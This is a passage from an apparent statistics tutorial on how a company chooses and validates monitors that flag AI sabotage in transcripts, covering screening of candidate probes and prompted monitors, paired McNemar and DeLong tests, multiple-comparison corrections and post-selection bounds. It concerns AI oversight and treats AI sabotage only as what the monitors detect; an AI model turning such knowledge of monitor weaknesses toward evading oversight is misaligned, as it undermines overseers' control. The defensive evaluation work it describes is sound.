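| True performance of the final choice | 75.4% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| Success when the bar is 10 points below the best candidate | 51% | 77% | 83% | 92% |
| Success when the bar is 5 points below the best candidate | 18% | 28% | 30% | 51% |

(The averages in the first and last columns are above one because tied candidates all went forward. A real team couldn't use the last column's rule, since it doesn't know which candidate is best.)

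Carrying several candidates forward recovered more than half of the 6.5 points that the top-candidate rule lost. The simple one-standard-error rule did nearly as well as the simulation-based algorithm. However, the top-candidate rule ranked candidates by the average of the two rates, while the study evaluated the final choice by the smaller of the two, so part of the rule's loss probably comes from screening on the wrong score. In the earlier studies, which used accuracy throughout, the gain from carrying several candidates forward was much smaller. A team that screens on the score it cares about should probably expect a gain closer to 1 point than to 4.

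The corrections mostly kept the rate of false claims within its limit. In the last study, fewer than 2% of tests produced a false claim about the final choice, below the limit of 2.5%. In the study of logistic regressions, the limit was 5%, but the rate rose to as much as 10% when the test set had only about 100 cases. The cause is the normal approximation in the test, which also affects tests of a single model. Westphal reports that without any correction, a team that declared success whenever the winner's score was above the bar would be wrong up to 50% of the time.

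Westphal and colleagues also constructed a worst case, in which every finalist is exactly at the bar on one rate and perfect on the other. With 20 finalists, a bar of 90% and 200 test cases, of which only 40 were positive, the false claim rate was nearly 14% against a limit of 2.5%. It took 20,000 cases to bring the rate down to the limit. When they spaced the finalists' true rates 0.1 points apart, about 1,800 cases were enough, 360 of them positive. Twenty detectors are unlikely to all be exactly at the bar, but a team with only a few dozen harmful cases should still use an exact test instead of the normal approximation, as Westphal and Brannath recommend for small samples.

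### One finalist or several

When only one finalist is tested, its test score is unbiased and its ordinary confidence interval is valid, so a regulator or an outside evaluator can check the result without special statistics. Westphal and colleagues cite a device that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its developers tested one model on 900 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it onto the market. Westphal and colleagues consider testing a single model reasonable when the earlier data are plentiful and resemble the cases the detector will face.

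The weakness of screening on separate data is that a bad choice at that stage is final. If the test shows that the finalist is poor, the team can't test the runner-up on the same cases without accounting for the first test.

Westphal and Brannath give a real example with 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate, which doctors had classified as normal or not. They developed 100 models on the first 1,594 recordings. The top model was 93.5% accurate in cross-validation, and they tested it and the seven others within one standard error of it on the last 532 recordings. Accuracy there ranged from 72.9% to 79.5%, and the model that had been top in cross-validation came last. A team that tested only that model would have ended up with 72.9%. The best of the eight scored 79.5%, or 78.7% after a correction for choosing it on the test data. Both figures are below the 80% threshold that they had set as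 an illustration.

All eight models got much worse, which suggests that the recordings had changed over time. AI monitors could get worse in the same way if engineers screen them on staged sabotage and then test them on transcripts closer to real work. Testing several finalists doesn't fix an unrepresentative screening set, but it gives the company a chance to notice that the ranking has changed.

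The benefit is smaller when both sets come from the same population. Suppose, as before, that the candidates' true rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points and that their errors are independent. The chosen candidate's true rate then averages 83.4% with one finalist, about 84.4% if the company chooses among four finalists on the test set, and 84.7% if it chooses among all 20. With four finalists, the winner's test score would be only about 1.3 points too high, which the company can correct for, compared with 6 points for the top screening score.

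A shortage of people can limit the number of finalists more than statistics does. Westphal and colleagues note that if a doctor makes the final decision with a model's help, each finalist model may need its own group of doctors, because a doctor who has already seen a case can't judge it afresh. The company would have the same problem if it wanted to test each monitor together with its human reviewers.

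The company should carry a single detector forward only if that detector is clearly ahead on a large and realistic screening set. If four detectors score 88, 87, 86 and 85 on 100 harmful transcripts, the company has no good reason to keep only the first.

### Dividing scarce cases

Harmless transcripts are easy to collect, so the real question is how to divide the 500 harmful ones. More screening cases lead to a better choice, and more test cases give a more precise estimate. With a single finalist and the same assumptions as above, the trade-off is:

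| Harmful cases for screening | Harmful cases for testing | Average true rate of the finalist | 95% margin on its test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 83.4% | ±3.6 points |
| 250 | 250 | 84.3% | ±4.5 points |
| 400 | 100 | 84.7% | ±7.1 points |

Carrying four finalists forward from the first split gives about the same true rate as carrying one from the even split, and it leaves 400 cases for the test. This is a practical reason to keep several finalists when harmful cases are scarce, since the test cases also help choose among them. However, the margin has to be somewhat wider than ±3.6 points because the winner is chosen from four.

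Westphal and Brannath advise estimating the chance of a successful test before running one. If that chance is low even under optimistic assumptions, they would skip the formal test and make no strong claims. The company could still use all 500 cases to choose a monitor and describe the result as provisional.

Luck can also enter through the way the transcripts are divided. *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance*, a thesis by Rink, includes an example with real data in which the selected model depended heavily on which cases went into which set. The company should divide its transcripts once, before it runs any candidate. If it tried several divisions and kept the one with the best test result, it would be selecting on the test set again.

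### Screening with fewer monitor runs

Running every candidate on every screening transcript wastes compute on candidates that are clearly poor. Probes take so little compute that this hardly matters for them, but running the company's ten prompted monitors on all 1,100 screening transcripts takes 11,000 LLM calls.

Successive halving reduces this number. As *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes it, the method runs all the candidates on a small batch of cases, keeps the better half, doubles the batch size and repeats until one candidate is left. Each candidate's score is its average over all the cases it has been run on. Every round takes about the same number of evaluations, because the batch size doubles as the number of candidates halves.

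The company can stop before only one monitor is left. It could run the ten prompted monitors on 33 harmful and 330 harmless transcripts, drop the worst five, and run the other five on the remaining transcripts. This takes 7,315 calls, a third fewer than before. Those five monitors and the probes then all have scores on the full screening set, so the company can apply the one-standard-error rule to them together.

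The risk is that a good monitor starts badly. If the monitors' errors are independent, the best of the ten has a little under a one in four chance of landing in the bottom half after 33 harmful transcripts. The chance falls to roughly one in ten if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, but errors are only correlated like this if all the monitors see the same batch. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) uses shared batches to choose among versions of the software that surrounds an AI agent. It also keeps the existing version in every round as a common reference, however badly it scores, and the company should do the same with its incumbent.

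How well halving works depends on how noisy the scores are. *Learning with a Budget* (2026) applied a version of it to classifiers that use different amounts of computation. The scores varied so little from one random split of the data to the next that the best classifier survived every round. A catch rate based on 33 transcripts is far noisier than those scores.

False alarms complicate the elimination step. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) describes a way to find the prompt that does best on one measure while staying within a limit on another, using both measures to decide which prompts to drop. The company has a similar problem, but a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would flag only about three of the first 330 harmless transcripts, and one that flagged five could easily be within the limit. In the first round, the company should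 drop a monitor for false alarms only if its rate is far above the limit.

Racing replaces the fixed schedule with a running comparison, in which the team drops a candidate, or stops altogether, as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) uses a race to choose which experiment will best reveal the fault in a machine-learning pipeline. After each batch, the method computes bounds on how useful each experiment is. If the leader isn't clearly ahead, the next batch goes to the leader or its closest rival, whichever has less data. With the same total number of runs, racing certified 48.1% of choices as within 10% of the best possible score, compared with 38.1% when every experiment got equal data. None of the certificates was wrong on separate data. Even without a certificate, the leader was usually a good choice, with an average shortfall of under 1%.

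Repeated looks at the data create their own multiple comparisons problem, so Guo's method divides the permitted 5% among them. Half goes to the first look, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The company doesn't need this precaution for screening, because the untouched test set protects it against false claims. It would need a similar precaution if it raced the four survivors on the test transcripts and stopped as soon as one looked good enough.

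## Testing the differences that remain

The company now runs the incumbent and the four survivors, labeled A to D in order of their screening scores, on the test set's 400 harmful and 4,000 harmless transcripts. The incumbent catches 304 of the harmful transcripts (76%) and A catches 326 (81.5%).

The 95% intervals around these two rates, 72% to 80% and 78% to 85%, overlap. Both detectors were run on the same transcripts, which makes the difference between them much easier to measure, but each interval is calculated for one detector alone and doesn't take this into account. Many readers would therefore read too much into the overlap and conclude that A might be no better.

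### Two detectors on the same transcripts

| | Incumbent caught it | Incumbent missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caught it | 286 | 40 | 326 |
| A missed it | 18 | 56 | 74 |
| Total | 304 | 96 | 400 |

The two detectors agree on 342 transcripts, which can't favor either of them. A's whole lead comes from the 58 discordant cases, 40 that only A caught and 18 that only the incumbent caught. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of harmful transcripts, the standard error of the difference is

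√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to 1.9 percentage points. If the company had tested the two detectors on separate sets of 400, the standard error would have been 2.9 points. It would have needed about 940 harmful transcripts per detector to do as well as it did with 400 shared ones.

The exact McNemar test uses only the discordant cases. If A and the incumbent have the same true positive rate, a discordant case is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

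p = Σ C(b + c, x) / 2^(b + c), for x from b to b + c

where C(b + c, x) is the number of ways to choose x cases out of b + c. Forty or more heads in 58 tosses has a probability of 0.0027. This is a one-sided test, which suits the company because it will switch only if a survivor is better. A two-sided test, which also looks for survivors that are worse, would double the p-value. The company has to decide between the two before it sees the results.

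The company should run the test on harmful and harmless transcripts separately. With ten times as many harmless transcripts as harmful ones, a pooled test would mostly measure false alarms. A monitor that caught 20 more cases of sabotage and raised 60 more false alarms would look worse, however much harm the company thinks a missed case would do.

The exact test gives fewer false positives than its 5% threshold allows because the number of heads is a whole number, so the p-value moves in jumps and usually can't equal exactly 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the error rates of two-sided versions for 9,595 combinations of settings, with 10 to 100 pairs each. At a nominal 5%, the exact test gave a false positive 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7%. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability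 of the observed result, averaged 3.5% and peaked just under 5%. It also needs fewer pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 25 points (80% power), with an average of 43 compared with 49 for the exact test.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, also notes that people often prefer mid-p in small and moderate samples. The exact test still has the advantage of guaranteeing its limit on false positives. The 9,595 settings all used a limit of 5%, while a company that corrects for several comparisons will use 1% or 2%. Either version is defensible if the company names it in advance. For A, the mid-p value is 0.0019.

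### Comparing whole curves

McNemar's test needs fixed thresholds. To compare AUROCs, the standard method is DeLong's test, which uses the fact that AUROC is the share of harmful–harmless pairs that a detector ranks correctly. It has four steps:

1. For each harmful transcript, find the share of harmless transcripts that score below it. Do this for both detectors and take the difference.
2. For each harmless transcript, find the share of harmful transcripts that score above it, and again take the difference between the detectors.
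3. Divide the variance of the first set of differences by the number of harmful transcripts and the variance of the second set by the number of harmless ones. Add the two results and take the square root. This is the standard error.
4. Divide the difference between the two AUROCs by the standard error and look up the result on the normal curve.

The test has a separate, independent version for detectors scored on different cases. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) explains when to use each version but reverses them when describing its own analysis, assigning the independent version to models tested on the same patients and the paired version to different groups of patients. When two detectors agree on most cases, the independent version can easily miss a real difference between them.

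DeLong's test can't handle partial AUROC, according to Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), so their widely used software package, *pROC*, uses a paired bootstrap instead. It resamples the harmful and harmless transcripts separately, computes both detectors' partial AUROCs on the same draw and records the difference. After 2,000 draws, the standard deviation of the recorded differences serves as the standard error. With 10,000 draws, the second significant digit of the result is fairly reliable too.

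The same procedure works for nearly any score, including the true positive rate at a chosen false positive rate. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), for example, uses DeLong's test for AUROC and a paired bootstrap for other measures, such as the true positive rate.

The choice of region of the ROC curve can decide the result. Robin and colleagues compared a neurological scale with a blood marker for predicting which of 141 brain hemorrhage patients would do badly. At false positive rates below 10%, the two had almost the same partial area (3.1% and 3.0%, p = 0.8). At true positive rates above 90%, the scale was clearly better (4.3% and 1.4%, p = 0.005). A team that looked at both regions and reported only the more flattering one would make an extra comparison without counting it.

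Whole-curve AUROC can also hide differences when two curves cross. Wechsung and Konietschke (2021), in *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves*, give an example with three markers for prostate cancer in 146 patients. The markers' curves are clearly separated in the middle but change order at the ends, and their total areas don't differ significantly. Wechsung and Konietschke instead count only the area where the false positive rate is low enough and the true positive rate is high enough. In their simulations, comparing this partial area often revealed a difference with fewer cases than comparing the total area.

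The bootstrap is much less reliable in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 cases. In simulations of paired yes-or-no data, many of them deliberately lopsided, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true difference only 76% of the time with 30 cases and 89% with 100. On real benchmark results, the figures were 91% and 95.5%. For differences between two rates, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one case to each discordant count before applying the usual formula. For A's lead over the incumbent, this interval runs from 1.7 to 9.2 points.

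### What counts as one case

All these tests assume that each transcript is an independent draw. Suppose the 400 harmful transcripts were 80 sabotage scenarios in five versions each. If A catches one version of a scenario and the incumbent misses it, the same will probably happen with the other four. Those five discordant cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

With m versions per scenario, the variance of the difference grows by a factor of

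1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation, between versions of the same scenario, of the difference between the two detectors. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 400 transcripts are worth about 133 independent ones. The standard error of A's lead rises from 1.9 to 3.3 points and its p-value from 0.003 to about 0.05. Scenarios that are equally hard for both detectors don't cause this problem, because they add nothing to the difference.

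The company can fix this by resampling whole scenarios. In a clustered bootstrap, it draws 80 scenarios with replacement, keeps all five versions of each one it draws, and recomputes the difference. To replace McNemar's test, it can toss a coin for each scenario and, on heads, swap the two detectors' results on all five versions. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share in which A's lead is at least as large as the observed lead. Medical studies with repeated measurements of the same subjects have the same problem. *Detection of porcine parainfluenza virus type-1 antibody in swine serum*, which compares three blood tests for a pig virus, uses a bootstrap that accounts for repeated measurements.

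The right unit depends on what the company wants to claim. If the transcripts come from five AI models and the claim is about those five, the company can resample scenarios within each model. If the claim is about AI models in general, each model is one case. Even if A beat the incumbent on all five, the p-value would be 1/2^5, or 0.03, however many transcripts each model produced. Running a prompted monitor several times on a transcript gives a steadier score for that transcript but doesn't add new cases.

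For the rest of the example, the 400 transcripts are again independent.

### Choosing the family of claims

A correction for multiple comparisons applies to a family, the set of claims that the company wants to protect together. Four families are common:

| Family | Question | Comparisons in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Each survivor against a fixed bar | Which ones meet a requirement? | 4 |
| Each survivor against the incumbent | Which ones would be an improvement? | 4 |
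| All pairs, including the incumbent | How do all five compare? | 10 |
| Each survivor against the best | Which ones could still be the best? | 3 for each survivor |

The choice of comparison can change the answer. Even D, which caught 305 harmful transcripts (76.25%), exceeds the 75.1% needed to show a true catch rate above 70%. But the incumbent also exceeds it, at 76%, so the result is no reason to replace the incumbent. Testing against a fixed rate makes sense when a contract or regulation sets a minimum catch rate.

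The company is replacing only one monitor, so it doesn't need to compare every pair. The number of pairs also grows quickly. The 20 candidates and the incumbent would make 210 pairs, and Arawjo's example of a grid of eight models and five prompts makes 780. A research team that wants to publish a full ranking may need this family of comparisons.

Comparison with the best is useful when there is no incumbent, or when several monitors are acceptable and the company wants to know which it can safely discard. The company drops a survivor if any other survivor is significantly better. The only serious mistake is to drop the one that is truly best, which happens only if one of the other three wrongly appears better. So the company splits the 5% across each survivor's three comparisons, at 1.67% each, and doesn't need to correct again for having checked four survivors. Suppose A catches 41 transcripts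 that D misses and D catches 20 that A misses. The p-value is 0.005, so the company can drop D. If the counts for A and C are 34 and 20, the p-value is 0.038, which is above 1.67%, so the company keeps C.

Wechsung and Konietschke's test for partial AUROCs handles all such families by writing each claim as a weighted sum of the detectors' scores. For instance, a comparison between the survivor and the incumbent gives the survivor a weight of 1, the incumbent −1 and the other detectors 0.

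The company wants to know whether to replace its incumbent, so it chooses the second family and tests four claims, one for each survivor.

### Four corrections

Under Bonferroni's correction, the simple division described earlier, each of m claims needs a p-value of at most 5%/m. This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer claims. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5%/m, the second with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, and accepts claims until a p-value exceeds its limit. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose m₀ of the claims are false. Until the procedure accepts one of them, all m₀ are still on the list, so the limit is at most 5%/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ has a p-value that low is at most m₀ × 5%/m₀ = 5%.

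The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims made that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × 5%/m. It accepts that claim and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of them exceed their own limits. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related, as they usually are when every survivor is compared with the same incumbent.

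If no survivor is better than the incumbent, any claim that one is better is false, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. The two rates differ when some claims are true, because each true claim that passes makes it easier for a false one to pass. If two survivors were much better than the incumbent and the other two were equal to it, Benjamini–Hochberg would make at least one false claim about 7% of the time with independent tests.

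The maxT method also controls the familywise error rate, but it uses the correlations between the tests. Westphal and colleagues describe a version that works as follows:

1. Divide each survivor's lead by its standard error to get a z-score.
2. Estimate how strongly the z-scores are correlated, from how often the detectors are right on the same transcripts.
3. Find the value that the largest of four normal variables with those correlations would exceed 5% of the time.
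4. Accept every survivor whose z-score is above that value.

Two survivors that catch nearly the same transcripts will be lucky or unlucky together. They offer fewer separate chances of a false claim than two very different survivors, so the method can set a lower limit. Bonferroni ignores this and always allows for the worst case. For four survivors, the limits are:

| Correlation between z-scores | Required z-score | Equivalent limit on each p-value |
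|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.08 | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.93 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% |

The four survivors' leads over the incumbent typically have a correlation of about 0.5 even when the survivors have nothing special in common, because bad luck for the incumbent raises all four leads at once. The correlation could be well above that for probes on neighboring layers. The Romano–Wolf method adds Holm's idea of recalculating the limit for the remaining survivors after accepting the top one. Both methods rely on approximations that can fail when there are few harmful cases, as Westphal and colleagues showed in worst-case simulations.

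### Passing on both error rates

A monitor that catches more sabotage because it flags more of everything isn't an improvement. The company therefore requires a survivor to have a higher true positive rate than the incumbent and a false positive rate at most half a percentage point above the incumbent's. Four survivors need eight tests, but the company only has to correct for four because each survivor must pass both of its tests.

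Suppose a survivor's catch rate is really no better than the incumbent's. The company makes a false claim about it only if the survivor passes both tests, and

P(passes both) ≤ P(passes the catch-rate test) ≤ limit

The false-alarm test can only lower this probability. The same holds if the false positive rate fails the requirement instead. So each test can use the full limit, and the larger of the two p-values is the survivor's p-value in Holm's or any other correction. Westphal and colleagues equivalently take the smaller of the two test statistics. They note that the bound is tight when a detector is exactly at the required level on one rate and perfect on the other, so the company can't use a looser limit.

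If the company instead announced an improvement whenever a survivor passed either test, a useless survivor would have two chances to pass by luck. The rule applies only to claims that need every part to be true. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) defines a claim of this kind in another setting. For example, an admissions algorithm should predict each of several acceptable measures of student success better than it predicts an applicant's race or gender.

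Requiring a survivor to pass both tests reduces statistical power. The tests use separate samples, one of harmful transcripts and one of harmless ones, so if a good survivor has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

The false-alarm test also has to show that a rise of half a point or more is unlikely. Finding no significant rise wouldn't be enough, because a test on a very small sample would also find none. Suppose A flags 42 of the 4,000 harmless transcripts and the incumbent flags 40, with 20 flagged only by A and 18 only by the incumbent. A's false positive rate is 0.05 points higher, with a standard error of 0.15. This difference is 2.9 standard errors below the half-point margin, so the p-value is 0.002. A's p-value for its catch rate is larger, at 0.0027. Assume the catch-rate p-value is also the larger of the two for each of the other three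 survivors, so that the catch rates decide every result.

### The four survivors

| | Caught only by survivor | Caught only by incumbent | Lead | One-sided exact p | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 18 | 5.5 points | 0.0027 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| B | 36 | 20 | 4.0 points | 0.022 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| C | 30 | 22 | 2.0 points | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| D | 25 | 24 | 0.25 points | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

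Using Holm's correction, the company would accept A and stop at B. Using Benjamini–Hochberg, it would accept A and B. It would also accept both with no correction, since both p-values are below 0.05.

If the company had tested all 20 candidates on these transcripts without screening them first, the Bonferroni limit would have been 0.0025. A's p-value of 0.0027 would have been above that limit, and the company would have had no proven improvement.

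B is so close to the limits that small choices of method decide whether it passes. Its mid-p value is 0.0166, which just passes Holm's limit of 0.0167. Its z-score of 2.14 fails the maxT limit of 2.16 for a correlation of 0.5 but passes the Romano–Wolf limit of 2.06 after A is removed. A's p-value is similarly close to the limit for 20 candidates, and its mid-p value of 0.0019 would have passed. A company that tried several methods and reported whichever one accepted B would bring back the problem the correction was meant to solve. It should write down the test, the family and the correction before it opens the test set.

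If the company wants to install only one monitor, B's result may not matter, because A passes under all these corrections and has the larger lead. It would matter if A were an expensive prompted monitor and B a probe that costs almost nothing to run.

### How the corrections perform in simulations

Arawjo compared these corrections while building evalstats, a free software package for testing differences between AI systems. The simulations had 3 to 20 systems scored on the same 15 to 1,000 cases and tested all pairs. Each setting had 500 repetitions. Power here is the chance that the truly best system comes out significantly different from every other one, which is a demanding standard. A second set of simulations drew small samples of 10 to 100 cases from real benchmark results for three or five models. For scores that are simply right or wrong, the averages were:

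| Correction | False claims, simulated data | Power, simulated data | False claims, real benchmarks | Power, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 15.3% |
| maxT | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |

The "false claims" columns give the familywise error rate when all the systems are equally good. Bonferroni and Holm have the same rate because any claim is then false, and both use the same threshold for the first one. The columns make Benjamini–Hochberg look safer than it is, because its extra false claims appear only when some systems really are better.

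The low power comes mainly from small samples and small differences, since the choice of correction changes it by only 1 to 5 percentage points. MaxT used more of the permitted 5%, but its power was about the same as Holm's. With continuous scores, every method had higher power and the pattern was similar, with 39.3% for Bonferroni, 40.5% for Holm and 45.5% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 cases or more, except when yes-or-no data is so lopsided that any system has fewer than five of the rarer outcome. The rate of false claims can then exceed the limit, and it reached 7.8% on real benchmark samples of only ten cases. Monitors often produce data like this on harmless transcripts, where a good one raises very few alarms. For such data, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which refines Holm's for all-pairs comparisons by ruling out impossible combinations of results.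 For example, if A equals B and B equals C, A can't differ from C. Comparisons with a single incumbent don't constrain each other this way, so the company would just use Holm.

Arawjo also wrote eight prompts for sorting customer support tickets, ran each on 120 tickets, and then drew random samples of 20. The top scorer on 20 tickets was worse than the best prompt 43% of the time. Corrected comparisons ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%, and they never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws. So 20 tickets usually provide too little evidence for corrected comparisons to tell the prompts apart.

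All these tests assume correct labels. If an LLM judge decides which transcripts are harmful, it may share blind spots with one of the monitors, especially if both use the same model, and its errors will then look like a real difference between monitors. Arawjo found that high agreement with human raters doesn't prevent this. In one set of simulations with yes-or-no scores, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement) produced false positives about 37% of the time.

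The proposed fix is prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the cases, the difference between their labels and the judge's gives an estimate of the judge's bias, and the test corrects for it. The corrected test is worth roughly

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab/N))

human-labeled cases, where N_lab is the number that people labeled, N is the total and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs. With 100 human labels out of 400 and ρ² of 0.6, that comes to about 182. The judge's labels help, but they don't turn 100 checked cases into 400.

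### What a correction costs

An engineer could object that the company is protecting itself against the wrong mistake. B seems to catch 4 points more sabotage than the incumbent, but under Holm's correction the company would ignore that difference because of an arbitrary limit.

Corrections reduce power. If a survivor truly leads by 5.5 points and disagrees with the incumbent as often as A does, it has about a 90% chance of passing an uncorrected test on 400 harmful transcripts. That chance falls to 74% with Bonferroni's limit for four survivors and to 53% with the limit for 20 candidates. To keep 80% power while correcting for four, the company would need about 50% more harmful transcripts than for an uncorrected test with the same power. Without a correction, though, four survivors that were no better than the incumbent would produce at least one false improvement about 14% of the time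 if the tests had a correlation of 0.5, and 19% if they were independent.

The company then has to compare the harm each mistake would do. If it handles 10 million transcripts a month and 10 in every 100,000 contain sabotage, there are 1,000 cases a month. Failing to detect a real 4-point improvement would mean missing 40 of them each month that B would have caught. Accepting a false improvement usually leads to fewer missed cases. A survivor that was really 4 points worse than the incumbent would almost never pass the test, so most false improvements are monitors about as good as the old one. The company would waste engineering time on the switch and wrongly believe that its oversight had improved.

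On those numbers, the objection holds for the decision to install. If switching is cheap and B is the best option available, the company can install it on a p-value of 0.022 or even 0.17, because the likely gain is larger than the likely loss. Westphal and colleagues similarly see no need to control false claims in early development, but they want that control once people need a reliable statement about performance, as when a medical device goes into use.

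A company makes such a statement when it tells its board, a regulator or an outside evaluator that the new monitor is better. Those readers can't see how many monitors it tried, and may relax other safeguards because of the claim. False claims also add up. If a company ran a contest like this every quarter for three years and found no real improvements, it could expect about 1.7 false announcements without a correction (12 × 14%) and at most 0.6 with one. A company can install B as a sensible bet and still report that the evidence for B is weaker than the evidence for A.

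The company can also lose less power without allowing more false claims. Westphal and colleagues suggest giving a larger share of the 5% to the detectors that looked most promising in earlier data. The company could allow 2% for A and 1% for each of the others.

The company could also test the survivors in order of their screening scores, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. It would make a false claim only if the first survivor in the order that is no better than the incumbent passed, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the example, A passes with a p-value of 0.0027, B passes with 0.022 and C fails, so the company could claim that A and B are improvements, with the same familywise guarantee as Holm's method. But if A had failed, the company couldn't have tested B, and screening scores of 88 and 87 out of 100 gave it little reason to be sure that A should go first.

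## Estimating how good the chosen detector really is

The test against the incumbent established that A catches more sabotage, but its p-value doesn't give A's catch rate. With enough transcripts, a monitor that catches 35% of sabotage could beat one that catches 30% with the same p-value. A scored 81.5% on the test. The company would have quoted B's score if B had come top, so it is quoting the highest of four scores, which tends to be slightly too high for the same reason as the highest of the 20 screening scores.

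Some remedies are meant to give a good single estimate of the detector's performance, and others a minimum that the company can safely promise.

### Fresh cases

The simplest remedy is to run the chosen detector once on labeled cases that played no part in choosing it. Its score on those cases is unbiased and an ordinary confidence interval is valid, even if the engineers never wrote down how they chose.

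If the company had promised beforehand to report A's rate whatever happened, 81.5% would already be such a score.

The weakness is the cost. With 200 fresh harmful transcripts, the 95% margin would be about ±5.5 points, compared with ±3.8 for the 400 in the test set. A company that can't collect more has to set aside part of what it has, and then it chooses less well. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give a formula for the average selection loss with two options whose true values differ by d:

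selection loss = d × Φ(−d / standard error of the difference)

Suppose two detectors are 3 points apart, with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points each on the full set of cases. The company loses 0.43 points on average if it uses all its cases to choose, and 0.68 points if it uses half.

Splitting also wastes information, because the cases used for choosing still carry some evidence about the winner's true rate, and an ordinary split ignores it. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) makes this point and derives more precise estimates that use both parts, though the best of these are hard to compute.

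Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss. The company chooses a monitor using one half of the cases and scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. But if monitor A wins on one half and monitor B on the other, the average describes neither, which is a problem for a company that will install only one.

People can also collect fresh cases once a monitor is in use, if they find and label real sabotage. Andrews and colleagues suggest comparing such later results with a corrected estimate, to see whether the winner's curse alone can explain a disappointing result. If A's catch rate in use fell far below the corrected range, the company should suspect that the sabotage had changed.

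### A lower bound for every finalist

Often the company needs a minimum, such as a catch rate that it can promise to an outside evaluator. It can compute a lower bound for each of its m finalists so that

P(any finalist's true rate is below its bound) ≤ 5%

If all the bounds hold at once, the winner's bound holds too, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the company picked the winner. Computing the bounds requires every finalist's results on every test case, but no new cases.

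Bonferroni's correction, with an ordinary bound for each finalist at an error level of 5%/m, would work but ignores the overlap between finalists. Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, take the overlap into account with a method based on bootstrap tilting, which asks how low the winner's true score could be before its measured score became implausible. It works as follows:

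1. Draw 10,000 bootstrap resamples of the test cases and score every finalist on each one.
2. Replace each score with its percentile among that finalist's own 10,000 scores, so that different finalists are comparable. Record the highest percentile in each resample. Find the value that 95% of these maxima don't exceed, as in the maxT method.
3. Tilt the data by giving less weight to cases that the winner got right and more to those it got wrong. This lowers its weighted score.
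4. Estimate how often a resample of the tilted data would score no higher than the winner's measured score. This takes no new resampling, because each existing resample can be weighted by how much likelier the tilt makes it.
5. Increase the tilt until that share equals the value from step 2. The winner's weighted score is now its lower bound.

In step 4, if the tilt gives case i a probability p_i of being drawn, a resample's weight is the product of n × p_i over its n cases. For a catch rate, the result is close to an exact binomial bound. The company looks for a true rate so low that a monitor with that rate would rarely catch as many as 326 of 400.

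Rink and Brannath tested the method on classifiers trained with 100 different settings, with only 50 to 150 cases in the final test set. They ran each combination of conditions 5,000 times and measured each classifier's true performance on 20,000 extra cases. Their bounds held at least 95% of the time in most conditions, and coverage varied less than with the six standard methods used for comparison. DeLong bounds for AUROC held too rarely. With small samples, testing several finalists also gave a slightly better final choice than testing one, and the corrected bounds were about as high as the usual bounds for a single finalist. Both advantages shrank as the samples grew.

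In a breast cancer example, six nearly identical classifiers were each 96.0% accurate on 175 test cases. The tilting bound for a single classifier chosen before the test was 92.9%. Allowing for the five extra finalists lowered the bound to 92.8% with the new correction, which accounts for the overlap, and to 91.3% with a correction that ignores it.

Tilting fails if the chosen detector makes no errors, because there are none to give more weight to. Rink and Brannath suggest an exact binomial bound in that case. Tilting can also be too cautious. In their simpler simulations, its bounds held more often than they needed to.

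### An estimate that is too high at most half the time

A lower bound is a poor forecast because it is meant to be too low 95% of the time. The company can use the same method to produce an estimate by raising the permitted error from 5% to 50%. The chance that at least one finalist's bound exceeds its true rate is then at most one half, so the chance that the winner's bound does is also at most one half, which makes the estimate median-conservative.

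With bell-shaped errors, the estimate is

winner's score − c × standard error

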